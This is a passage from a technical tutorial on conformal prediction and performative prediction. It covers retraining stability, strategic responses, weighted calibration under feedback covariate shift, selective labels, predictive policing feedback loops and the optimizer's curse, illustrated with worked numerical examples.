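| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

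If any two different forecasts are at distance 1, then L is only 0.1, because any two rows are 0.1 apart in total variation. Naming C is the only stable forecast. But if the app starts by naming A, retraining makes it alternate between B and A forever, even with unlimited data.

Coverage also falls. If the app's score ranks C last, its prediction set can be {A, B}, which contains the busiest road 70% of the time while the app alternates but only 60% of the time at the stable point. With a 65% target, the app would pass every calibration check and still be five percentage points short at the stable point, however much data it collected.

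The proof also requires any predictor's loss to exceed the best predictor's loss by at least μ times the distance between them, which rules out near-ties. In the example, this holds with μ = 0.1. If the condition also holds at the stable point, it limits how far retraining can go wrong. Let g be the best predictor on D(f).

1. On D(f), f* does worse than g by at least μ × d(g, f*). On D(f*), g does worse than f* by at least the same amount.
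2. For a loss between 0 and 1, moving from one distribution to the other changes the difference between two predictors' losses by at most twice the total variation distance, which is at most 2L × d(f, f*).
3. Therefore 2μ × d(g, f*) ≤ 2L × d(f, f*), and each round multiplies the distance to f* by at most L/μ.

The factor is L/μ, not L, and for the app it is exactly 1. A correct version of the theorem could require L < μ, which restricts the loss as well as the population. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) also restricts the loss. It allows models that are not convex in their parameters, but the loss must still be strongly convex in the predictions. When the class of models isn't convex, the paper's theorem guarantees only that retraining gets close to a stable classifier.

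The parametric algorithm has a narrower problem. Its proof uses the contraction result of Perdomo and colleagues, who measure sensitivity by Wasserstein distance, but L measures it by total variation. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0.3 + 1.5θ and variance 1. Then L is about 0.6, and with squared loss ρ is also about 0.6, so the theorem should apply. The stable forecast is −0.6. But each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from that value by 1.5, so a forecast that starts at 0 moves to 0.3, 0.75 and 1.425. This problem does not arise for yes-or-no outcomes like those on the crowdfunding site, because the two distances are then equal.

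### Measuring L, and stable points that do harm

L also depends on the units used for the predictor. If the bank states its cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, distances between cutoffs grow a hundredfold and L falls from 0.5 to 0.005, although no applicant behaves differently. So L < 1 is informative only when the scale is tied to the loss. The ratio L/μ ties them together, because changing the units changes L and μ by the same factor.

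A firm must also know L, which Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating from pilot deployments. If L is 1 or more, they recommend limiting how strongly the predictor affects decisions, since collecting more data wouldn't help. But L is the steepest response between any two predictors, and pilots show only the responses between the predictors deployed in them. If people react to a cutoff outside the range of the pilots, the estimate will be much too low.

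A guarantee may hold at a stable point where the model performs poorly. Retraining led one version of the crowdfunding site to its worst forecast. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a population's only stable model can be worse than the best one by any margin. In their one-dimensional example, the data always equal z = εθ, where ε is the sensitivity, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The stable model is θ = 0, and retraining converges to it when ε is below γ/β. But when ε is above γ/(2β), the risk is highest at 0, so in the upper half of the range where retraining converges, it can lead to the worst model available.

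Coverage can be the same under two forecasts that lead to very different outcomes. Suppose 10% of banks fail if the forecast probability of failure is 10%, and 90% fail if it is 90%. The set {survives} then has 90% coverage under the first forecast, and {fails} has 90% coverage under the second. Both guarantees are valid, and they are equally precise because each set contains one outcome, but far more banks fail under the second forecast.

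### Preparing for strategic responses

Strategic classification studies people who change their features to get a better result from a model. Mahrous and Di Pietro describe people who gain in proportion to their score and lose c times the square of the distance they move. Each person moves by θ/(2c), where θ denotes the model's parameters, so halving c doubles the shift.

Some of these changes are real improvements and others are superficial. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) gives the example of job interviews. Candidates who prepare may improve the skills the interview assesses, but those who memorise common questions may score higher without becoming better at the job. A given score is then weaker evidence of ability.

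Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, protect against superficial changes without waiting for a stable point. The engineer lists the ways people might alter their features, scores each calibration case under every alteration, and keeps that case's largest score. These worst-case scores are exchangeable too, so their usual quantile gives sets that cover the truth with probability at least 1 − α under all listed alterations at once.

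Suppose restaurants attract more customers when delivery forecasts are short, so they understate order sizes to lower the forecasts by up to 5 minutes. The nine calibration errors (actual time minus forecast) are 1, −2, 3, −4, 6, −7, 9, −12 and 20 minutes. The largest absolute errors the restaurants could cause are 6, 3, 8, 4, 11, 7, 14, 12 and 25. The eighth smallest is 14, so the firm quotes ±14 minutes instead of ±12.

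To build the list, Csillag and colleagues suggest assuming that people weigh the benefit of each change against its cost, then varying the cost until nobody changes anything. If the real response is not on the list, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between the real response and the closest one on the list. This bound is weak for responses without randomness, because even a tiny difference in everyone's response makes the distance 1. Csillag and colleagues therefore advise adding randomness to the listed responses.

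The method assumes that outcomes stay the same, so it can handle false order sizes but not a loan that makes default more likely. Mahrous and Di Pietro add that sets built for the worst response may be wider than necessary if the population settles on a milder one.

### Lowering a threshold in safe steps

Equilibrium coverage guarantees do not apply to the rounds before retraining settles. *Performative Risk Control*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, protects those rounds by keeping the model fixed and changing only a threshold t. A higher threshold makes decisions more cautious. For example, a bank with a high threshold approves few loans automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. The risk of a threshold is the expected loss on the data that results from using it, and the bank wants to keep this risk below a limit α.

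The bank starts with a threshold so high that the loss is zero. In each round:

1. It collects a batch of cases under its current threshold.
2. For each lower threshold t, it adds up the average loss that t would have had on this batch, a margin c for sampling error, and a guard of τ × (current threshold − t) for the applicants' reaction.
3. It moves to the lowest threshold whose total is at most α, and stops once the steps become too small.

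Suppose the bank's threshold starts at 1, and every 0.1 cut from it adds 0.05 to the loss. With α = 0.3, c = 0.04 and no guard, the threshold would drop straight to 0.48. With the guard set to τ = 1.4, it moves to 0.86, then 0.76, then 0.69, and approaches 0.48 if applicants do not react.

The guarantee requires τ to be at least the sensitivity, here the most the distribution of losses can shift per unit change in the threshold. Applicants' reaction to a step then adds no more risk than the guard already allows for. With probability 1 − δ, every threshold the bank uses has risk at most α. The final one also has risk at least α − Δα, where Δα is a tolerance the user chooses, so it isn't needlessly strict. This tolerance must exceed 2c, which requires enough data in each round. The theorem also assumes that the loss falls continuously as the threshold rises, though Li and colleagues expect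 it to extend to losses that jump.

The sensitivity can be above 1, in which case the bank takes smaller steps. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the bank controls the risk on data from its current threshold and doesn't need to find a stable predictor. If the loss is 1 whenever a prediction set misses the outcome, the risk is the miss rate. The delivery firm whose couriers react to the quoted margin could therefore start with a very wide interval and narrow it towards ±24 minutes, keeping coverage at 80% or more throughout. Its ordinary recalibration started at ±12 and covered too few orders in every round.

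Li and colleagues tested the method on public credit records, using a sample in which about 43% of applicants defaulted. The loss counted defaulters whom the model approved automatically. Simulated applicants could cut their predicted risk by 0.3 if that would get them approved. The researchers set α = 0.3, Δα = 0.082 and δ = 0.1, used 2,000 cases per round, and calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. With τ = 1 or 2, almost no run ended outside the permitted range. The failure rate rose above 10% only somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, so the required guard was at least 2.7 times as large as this population needed. The limit on the loss was also loose, because it applied to all applicants and so let the bank approve about seven in ten of those who would default.

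When defaults are rare, a limit on the average loss has little effect. In the researchers' second test, 6.4% of applicants defaulted, and each default cost a random amount between 0 and 1, so approving everybody would produce an average loss of only 0.032. The researchers instead limited the average of the worst 10% of losses to 0.25. That average would be 0.32 if the bank approved everybody. This required 10,000 cases per round and a guard of at least ten times the sensitivity. With τ = 2, the final risk stayed within the permitted range. In both tests, the researchers could calculate the sensitivity because they had written the rule that applicants followed. A real bank would have to estimate it before taking its first step.

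## Coverage guarantees when an agent chooses its own inputs

A system can lose coverage through its choice of cases, even if nobody reacts to it. Suppose an assistant books hotels and predicts the rating each guest will give. In its calibration data, 90% of stays were at chain hotels, where its intervals miss the rating 5% of the time, and 10% were at guest houses, where they miss it 55% of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so coverage is 90%. But guest houses are cheaper, so in use the assistant books them for 90% of stays. The miss rate rises to 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 55% = 50%, although the hotels, guests and model have not changed.

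Because only the mix of stays has changed, an engineer can correct the margin of error without new data. Chain stays are now a ninth as common as in the calibration data, and guest-house stays are nine times as common. The engineer can match the new mix by counting each chain stay in the calibration data as 1/9 of a case and each guest-house stay as 9, then find the margin that covers 90% of the weighted total. This margin will be much wider, because it can miss at most 11% of guest-house stays even if it covers every chain stay.

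Weighting the calibration cases reduces the effective amount of data. Out of 1,000 cases, the 100 guest-house stays carry 900 of the total weight of 1,000, so the threshold depends almost entirely on them. Statisticians often measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / (900 × (1/9)² + 100 × 9²), or about 123. Coverage therefore varies between calibration samples about as much as it would with 123 unweighted cases, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points instead of the 0.9 expected with 1,000 unweighted cases.

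### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues turned this repair into a general method called weighted conformal prediction. The importance weight w(x) is the probability (or density) of input x under the new distribution divided by its probability (or density) under the old one. Each calibration case and the new case get a share of the total weight in proportion to their w(x). The method treats the new case's score as infinite because its outcome is still unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added from the lowest score up, reach at least 1 − α.

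The proof imagines that somebody has shuffled the n + 1 cases, so that nobody knows which one is new.

1. In ordinary conformal prediction, each case is equally likely to be the new one.
2. Under covariate shift, the probability of the data with case i as the new one is the probability of all n + 1 cases under the old distribution, multiplied by w(xᵢ). Only the second factor depends on i, so case i is the new one with probability proportional to w(xᵢ).
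3. The new case's score is therefore a random draw from the weighted list of scores, and it is at or below the list's 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Treating the unknown score as infinite can only raise the threshold.

In the airfoil test, using the true weights raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between random splits of the data than without the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues then ran ordinary conformal prediction without the shift, using only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size, and coverage varied by almost exactly the same amount. The formula for effective sample size is a rule of thumb, but it worked well here.

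### Choices that depend on the calibration data

These weights don't account for feedback covariate shift, in which the agent's choices depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and worked out the weights for a single choice. The weight of case i now depends on how likely the agent would have been to choose xᵢ after learning from all the other cases, including the new one.

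Suppose the assistant has made two bookings at random, one at hotel A, which got 2 stars, and one at hotel B, which got 4. For its third booking, it picks the better-rated hotel with probability 0.9, or tosses a coin if it has tried only one of them. It books B. To decide whether the prediction set for this booking should include 1 star, an engineer provisionally gives it that rating and works out how likely each of the three bookings was to have come last.

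| Booking assumed to be last | Earlier bookings | Chance of choosing that hotel | Share of weight with feedback | Share with ordinary weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, 1 star | A 2, B 4 | 0.9 | 60% | 47% |
| B, 4 stars | A 2, B 1 | 0.1 | 7% | 47% |
| A, 2 stars | B 4, B 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 5% |

Ordinary weights use the assistant's actual preference for B throughout, so they treat both bookings at B alike. But the 4-star booking probably did not come last, because without it the assistant would have preferred A.

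The engineer has to repeat this for every possible outcome, retraining the model once per case each time. For some simple models, such as ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), Fannjiang and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only n + 1 fits in total. With plenty of data, the engineer can avoid the problem by letting the agent learn from only part of the data and calibrating on the rest. The agent's choice then doesn't depend on the calibration cases, so ordinary weights are correct again.

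Fannjiang and colleagues tested their method on fluorescent proteins. They used two parent proteins that differ at 13 positions, for which an earlier laboratory study had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations. They trained a ridge regression on 96 to 384 random variants. The design algorithm then picked a new variant with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). When λ is 0, all variants are equally likely to be picked. As λ grows, the algorithm increasingly picks the variants with the highest predicted brightness.

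With a 90% target and 2,000 runs per setting, coverage for the blue wavelength was at most 92.4%, so the sets were not much larger than necessary. But with 96 training variants and λ = 6, many sets contained the entire range of brightness. Ordinary weights have no guarantee here, but they usually gave even larger sets, so in this experiment they erred toward too much coverage rather than too little.

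The intervals also showed when λ was too high. For the red wavelength, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2, fewer designs had intervals entirely above the brightness of one of the parents. A designer could use this to choose λ, though choosing a policy with such weights brings further problems.

A second experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, used several million labelled sequences to train a neural network and 10,000 others for calibration. Coverage was close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. At λ = 7, however, more than 17% of the designs got a set that contained every possible value. Such sets always include the true value, so the remaining, informative sets must have included it only about 88% of the time.

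A prediction set becomes infinite when the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α, because the calibration cases' shares then add up to less than 1 − α. With 1,000 calibration cases whose weights average 1 and a 90% coverage target (α = 0.1), this happens when the agent is more than about 111 times as likely to pick an input as the old sampling was.

### A formula for any distribution

Prinster and colleagues noticed that the shuffling argument does not depend on any particular kind of shift. If f is the joint probability density of all n + 1 cases in order, the probability that case i came last is

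(sum of f over all orderings that end with case i) / (sum of f over all orderings).

Weighting the cases by these shares guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for any f. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering is equally likely, so each case's share is 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary method.

In general, though, nobody can use the formula as it stands. The number of orderings grows too quickly, from 3.6 million for the delivery firm's nine calibration orders and one new order to about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 20 calibration cases and one new case. The engineer would also have to know f, and anyone who knew f could calculate the chance of each outcome directly, without conformal prediction. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge both obstacles and treat the formula as a starting point. An engineer writes down what they know about f, cancels whatever is the same in every ordering, and calculates the rest.

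This works for multi-step feedback covariate shift, in which the agent makes a series of choices and learns from the result of each. The density f is then the product of the probabilities that the agent chooses each input, given everything it has seen, and the probabilities of each outcome, given its input. The outcome probabilities are the same in every ordering, so they cancel. This leaves only the probabilities given by the agent's selection rule, which its designers know.

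The number of orderings is still a problem. Reordering the initial random cases among themselves changes nothing, but 32 such cases followed by ten choices leave 33 × 34 × … × 42, or about 5 × 10¹⁵, terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors for the last few choices. Keeping three reduces the number of terms to 40 × 41 × 42 = 68,880. Their proof covers only the full calculation, so the support for the shortened version is experimental.

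In an experiment on the same fluorescent proteins, an algorithm designed one variant after another and learned from each. A ridge regression started from 32 variants and made five designs. Coverage fell below the target at some point with both ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step method, but stayed above it throughout with weights that went back two steps. With a neural network and ten designs, weights that went back three or four steps also kept coverage on target, though some intervals were infinite.

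Another test used active learning, in which an agent requests labels mainly for the inputs it is least certain about. Over 70 requests on each of four datasets, three-step weights kept coverage on target. Coverage fell below target with ordinary conformal prediction, the one-step method and an online method that adjusts its threshold after each outcome. Accounting for three steps was evidently enough here, but an agent whose early choices had more influence on its later ones might need more.

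In the runs that kept calibration data separate, a coin toss decided whether each new result went into the training or calibration data, so the calibration data filled up with cases the agent had chosen. An engineer could instead keep the original calibration set and hide both it and the resulting intervals from the agent. Ordinary weights would then stay valid at every step. But the agent may move further and further from the old cases, which lowers the effective sample size.

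To prevent infinite intervals, Prinster and colleagues capped how strongly the agent could prefer any one input, so that the new case's share of the one-step weights stayed below α. In the active-learning tests, this removed all infinite intervals without lowering coverage below the target. The agent sometimes learned more slowly at first, but the cap loosened as data accumulated, and on most datasets its final accuracy was about the same as without the cap.

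### Where the weights fail

Weighting corrects only for the choice of inputs, so it requires the relation between input and outcome to stay fixed. Suppose the repaired intervals cover all chain stays and miss 11% of guest-house stays. If the assistant's bookings then overcrowd the guest houses and raise the miss rate there to 30%, coverage drops to 73%. The weights don't adjust for this, because they depend only on how often each kind of hotel appears. The methods of the previous section are needed when the population reacts to the agent's choices.

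The relation can also change when an agent uses information missing from the recorded inputs. If the assistant reads reviews and prefers guest houses that have just changed owners, but the calibration data record only the type of hotel, then the guest houses it picks differ from those in the calibration data in a way the weights can't correct. Similarly, the office assistant that rearranges a shared folder would have to record the folder's state as part of the input, because the same request could lead to a different outcome after the folder has changed.

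The old data must also overlap with the new choices. If only 1% of the calibration stays had been at guest houses, each would need a weight of 90, and the 1,000 cases would count as about 12 equally weighted ones. The largest error among the ten guest-house stays would then set the threshold. If there had been no guest-house stays, the ordinary weight would require division by zero. Prinster and colleagues show that their formula can still give an answer by assigning all the weight to the new case. The prediction set then contains every possible outcome, so the coverage guarantee holds but the set is uninformative.

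Overlap is especially hard to achieve when an agent always takes its highest-rated option, because every other option then has zero probability. In the experiments above, the agents chose at random, with better options more likely to be chosen.

Finally, the engineer has to know the probabilities. If the assistant books guest houses 90% of the time but the engineer believes it does so 50% of the time, the repaired intervals could cover every chain stay but miss 20% of guest-house stays. Actual coverage would then be 82%. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that designers who can't write down the probabilities can estimate them by running the selection procedure many times. This is probably much harder for an agent that chooses after a long series of web searches, since it may never see the same options twice.

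An engineer with many unlabelled inputs from both periods can instead train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. Each input's weight is then proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the input is new. On the airfoil data, Tibshirani and colleagues got 91.0% coverage with both logistic regression and a random forest. Logistic regression had exactly the right form for the shift they had created. The random forest sometimes estimated p as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99. The data also had only five features, and ratios of probabilities become harder to estimate as the number of features grows.

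### Outcomes the agent never sees

The hotel assistant eventually gets a rating for every stay it books. A bank sees every application, but it learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the bank refuses everyone below a cutoff, it has no repayment records for that group, so no weighting of the accepted applicants can show how often its prediction sets would fail for those it refused.

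The bank can restore overlap by accepting a few of these applicants at random. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 applicants are above the cutoff, and the bank also lends to 5% of the other 4,000. It gets 200 more outcomes, each with a weight of 20. The effective sample size is 10,000² / (6,000 + 200 × 20²), or about 1,160, even though the bank has 6,200 outcomes. The bank can then calibrate prediction sets for all applicants, but it has to make 200 loans that it expects to be riskier.

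Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a lender that retrains its model only on the people it accepted. They prove that a single round of retraining can move the model as far from the correct fit as its range allows, even if applicants do not react at all.

In their example, every applicant would repay, but 90% belong to one group and 10% to another. The model has a single parameter θ, which can't be negative. Raising it raises the forecast for the small group and lowers the forecast for the large one by the same amount. The lender accepts anyone whose forecast chance of repayment is at least 50%. If the lender could see every outcome, its best choice would be θ = 0, which gives everyone 50%. But after the lender deploys any positive θ, it sees only the small group, all of whom repay, so refitting pushes θ to its maximum. If that maximum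 is 3, the forecasts become 95% and 5%. The lender refuses 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and its records contain no evidence of the mistake. The example is contrived, since a more flexible model would not have to lower one forecast to raise the other, though it would still have no data on the large group.

The remedy uses the real outcomes of accepted applicants and the worst plausible outcomes of rejected applicants. It requires a limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change with an applicant's features. For example, suppose 80% of applicants at the cutoff repay, and this share can change by at most 10 percentage points for every 50 points of credit score. Then applicants 100 points below the cutoff repay with a probability between 60% and 100%. If ordinary retraining with every outcome visible would converge, the method keeps the model within a bounded distance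 of the stable model. The proof does not show that the new method converges or cover prediction sets.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 400 rounds of lending, with 100,000 applicants per round, based on real credit-score data. Their method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives they tried, including retraining on accepted applicants only. One alternative, a standard correction for missing outcomes, diverged. They suspect this happened because a strict cutoff violates the correction's assumptions.

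In the main runs, the researchers gave the method the correct limit on how fast repayment can change. A real bank can't learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, because it concerns people the bank has refused. In a further test, the researchers estimated the limit from a small group of applicants accepted at random. Setting it 50% too high or too low did not noticeably change the average loss. The low limit brought the model closer to the stable one, but it no longer guaranteed that the assumed range contained the true chance of repayment.

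### The policing urn

Police patrols have the same problem, because officers mostly discover crime where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with a version of Pólya's urn. A city has two areas, and an urn holds marbles of two colours, one for each area. Each day, the police draw a marble, put it back and send their only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another marble of that colour. The marbles represent recorded crime, so an area with more recorded crime is more likely to be patrolled.

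If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols that go to A settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one marble of each colour, that value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The recorded incidents then follow Pólya's original urn and so are exchangeable. A conformal prediction set for where the next incident will be recorded can therefore have valid coverage, even though no one can tell from the records that the two areas have equal crime. Ensign and colleagues make a related criticism of PredPol, a commercial system that they say predicts where incidents will be recorded rather than where crime will happen.

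If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, a fair split would send 48% of patrols to A. In the model, A's share instead falls to zero with probability 1, but this can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, A's marble count grows as B's count to the power 10/11. If both start at one, A has about 285,000 marbles when B has a million, so A still gets 22% of patrols. Over any realistic period, the luck of the early draws could matter more than the gap between the crime rates.

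Residents also report crimes themselves, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run split when the record combines both sources. If residents' reports reflect the true rates of 10% and 11%, their formula gives:

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the complete runaway, but some distortion remains as long as discovered incidents have any weight. The model also makes an optimistic assumption about the police data, that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. If residents of one area report fewer of the crimes they see, relying on reports would introduce a different error.

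Ensign and colleagues show that changing the data fed into such a system can stop the runaway feedback without altering the system itself. One possible way is to use importance weights. If the officer had a 20% chance of visiting A on a given day and found a crime there, the record would count it as five crimes. Each area's average daily count would then equal its true crime rate, however the patrols were split. But if the chance of a visit fell to one in a thousand, a single discovery would count as a thousand crimes, and if it fell to zero, no weight could make up for the missing visits.

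## The optimizer's curse: choosing the action with the best predicted score

Suppose an assistant estimates each hotel's quality from a few reviews and books the one with the highest estimate. The stay will tend to be worse than predicted, even if the estimates are right on average, because picking the highest estimate favours hotels with lucky reviews as well as good hotels. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it does not depend on any particular kind of error.

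### Why the winning estimate is too high

Let n options have true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages the option's true value. Call the option with the highest estimate c (for "chosen") and the option with the highest true value b (for "best"). Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

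1. V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b, because no option has a higher true value than b.
2. V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b, because no option has a higher estimate than c.
3. V_b − μ_b averages zero, because b's estimate is unbiased and the errors have no influence on which option is b.

The overestimate V_c − μ_c therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors sometimes push another option's estimate above b's. The estimate for any option named in advance is unbiased, but which option is c depends partly on the errors.

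The proof works for errors of any shape, whether or not they are independent, but we need to assume more to calculate the size of the overestimate. Suppose every hotel truly deserves 7 out of 10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the best-looking of ten hotels has an average estimate of 7.77. With 100 hotels, the average rises to 8.25. The growth is slow. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper limit of √(2 log n) standard deviations for the average highest error among n hotels, which is about 5.3 for a million hotels.

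The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. In a published correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of the errors. The average overestimate is 0.85 when Δ is 0, 0.54 when Δ is 1, and 0.21 when Δ is 2. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two. The original figures match the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, so they leave out the loss from choosing the wrong option, which happens 27% of the time when Δ is 1.

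Errors that all options share don't contribute to the curse, because they don't affect the ranking. If reviewers in one city are generous to every hotel, the assistant will overestimate all of them equally. When a shared error makes up three-quarters of each estimate's variance, the curse is half as large as it would be with independent errors.

### A curse without any shift

The hotels in this example deserve 7 before and after the booking, no guest or owner reacts to it, and the reviews are a fair sample of guests' opinions. In a second batch of reviews from the same week, the chosen hotel would have averaged about 7, which would have exposed the error. With performative shift, a second batch of data from before deployment wouldn't reveal the error caused by deployment.

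The two problems can add up. If the assistant's bookings also overcrowd the hotel and lower its quality to 6.8, the gap between estimated and actual quality grows from 0.77 to 0.97. Feedback covariate shift can also occur, because an agent that picks high predictions changes the mix of inputs. But the optimizer's curse would remain even if all the hotels had identical features and their reviews differed only by chance.

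The optimizer's curse also affects randomized trials. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) studies trials in which researchers test several policies and report the effect of the one that performed best. The usual estimate of that effect is biased and the usual confidence interval is unreliable, even when the randomization works perfectly.

### Choosing the action with the lowest risk bound

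A safety bound has the same weakness. Suppose an agent can tidy a database in 20 ways, all with the same true risk of deleting something important. An engineer tests each one separately and calculates a 95% upper bound on its risk, so each bound has a 5% chance of falling below the true risk. The agent then picks the action with the lowest bound.

Because the true risks are equal, the lowest bound is false whenever at least one of the 20 is false. If the tests are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

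| Number of equal options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one, in standard deviations | Chance that the lowest 95% risk bound is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99.4% |

If the errors are normal, each bound is the estimated risk plus 1.64 standard deviations. The lowest of 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the true risk, so the lowest bound is on average about 0.2 standard deviations below it.

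The failure rate can also be lower or higher than 64%. If one action is much safer than the rest, the agent almost always picks it, and its bound is false about 5% of the time. The rate is also 5% if all 20 bounds fail together. But if exactly one bound fails each time, and each action's bound fails equally often, the lowest bound is always false. Every action's bound is correct 95% of the time in all of these cases, so the engineer can't work out from that alone how often the chosen action's bound is correct.

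### When one prediction set is enough

Comparing many actions does no harm if they all depend on the same unknown outcome. Suppose the assistant must book a flight home after a meeting, and a prediction set with 90% coverage puts the end of the meeting between 4 and 6 o'clock. The assistant finds each flight's worst result across the ending times in the set, then books the flight whose worst result is best. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that this max–min rule is the best use of such a set for someone who wants a result they can count on with a given probability.

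Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a short proof that the choice does not weaken the guarantee. If the meeting ends within the set, the result of every flight, including the one the assistant chose, is at least as good as its worst case over the set. The guarantee therefore fails only when the meeting ends outside the set, which happens at most 10% of the time, however many flights there are. Simeone assumes that the agent cannot modify its environment, so the proof no longer holds if the host ends the meeting early or late because of the flight.

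The guarantee limits how often the promise fails but not how bad the failures are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add a penalty for outcomes outside the set. If an action's worst loss is L_in inside the set and L_out outside it, and L_out is larger, its expected loss can be as high as

L_in + α(L_out − L_in).

Suppose the 7 o'clock flight costs at most $20 in waiting time if the meeting ends by 6, but $600 if the traveller misses it. With α = 0.1, its expected cost could reach 20 + 0.1 × 580 = $78. A 9 o'clock flight that the traveller will certainly catch, and that costs at most $60 in waiting time, is the better choice, but the max–min rule would select the 7 o'clock flight.

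Unlike the flights in this example, each hotel has its own outcome. A prediction set for one hotel gives no information about the others, and each set can miss separately. An engineer therefore has to correct for the selection, and every way of doing this has a drawback.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew about the options beforehand. Suppose hotels' true ratings follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate V has a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the expected true rating given the estimate is

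m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

The fraction is always below 1, so the formula pulls estimates towards the mean, and it pulls noisier estimates further. With m = 7 and τ = σ = 0.5, the fraction is one-half, and an estimate of 8.5 becomes 7.75.

The curse disappears because the corrected estimate is the average true value given all the estimates the assistant has seen. The assistant chooses using only those estimates, so its choice adds no further information about the errors. So on average, the chosen hotel's rating equals its corrected estimate.

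If all estimates are equally noisy, the formula changes the expected scores but not their ranking. If some are noisier than others, the choice can change too. Suppose a hotel with many reviews has an estimate of 8.2 and an error of 0.25, while one with few reviews has an estimate of 9.0 and an error of 0.75. The formula gives 7.96 for the first and 7.62 for the second, so the assistant should book the first.

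This works only if the prior is right. If all 100 hotels deserve 7 but the engineer assumes τ = 0.5, the winning estimate of 8.25 shrinks only to about 7.6, so half the overestimate remains. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because somebody has to supply these distributions. With many similar options, an engineer can estimate τ, because the variance of the estimates should be about τ² + σ². If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7 and their errors have one of 0.5, τ must be about 0.49. An agent comparing a handful of unfamiliar plans can't do this, so it would have to rely on the kind of assumption that conformal prediction was designed to avoid.

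### Wider bounds and fresh tests

An engineer can avoid needing a prior by making all the bounds hold at once. If each of 20 bounds has a failure probability of 0.25% instead of 5%, the chance that any of them fails is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. The chosen bound is then valid at least 95% of the time, regardless of how the agent chooses or how the errors are related.

With normal errors, this raises the margin from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations. The effect is larger for conformal sets, because an informative set with 99.75% coverage needs at least 399 calibration cases per action, compared with 19 for 95% coverage. The engineer also has to count every action the agent could have chosen, which is difficult when the agent invents and discards plans as it works.

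Another solution is to test the chosen action again on fresh data. The fresh data did not influence the choice, so an ordinary 95% bound is valid. Suppose the engineer can run 4,000 trials for 20 actions that each fail about 5% of the time. If she divides the trials equally and uses simultaneous bounds, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. If she uses 2,000 trials to choose an action and the other 2,000 to test it, the margin is about 0.8 points. But she then chooses using 100 trials per action instead of 200, so she is more likely to miss the safest one.

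She must also accept the result of the fresh test. Suppose all 20 actions are just above the permitted risk, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If she tests one after another until one passes, she has a 64% chance of approving an action she should have rejected. To keep that chance at or below 5%, she can fix the number of fresh tests in advance and divide the 5% among them.

### Prediction sets for selected cases

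A chemist with a limited budget may test only the compounds that a model rates as most promising. *Confidence on the Focal* by Jin and Ren (2024) cites an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data in which prediction sets with a permitted miss rate of 1% missed more than 30% of the seemingly promising compounds. This can happen because the 1% is an average over all compounds. Sets that miss 10 of 1,000 compounds meet the target even if all 10 are among the 30 that the chemist selects.

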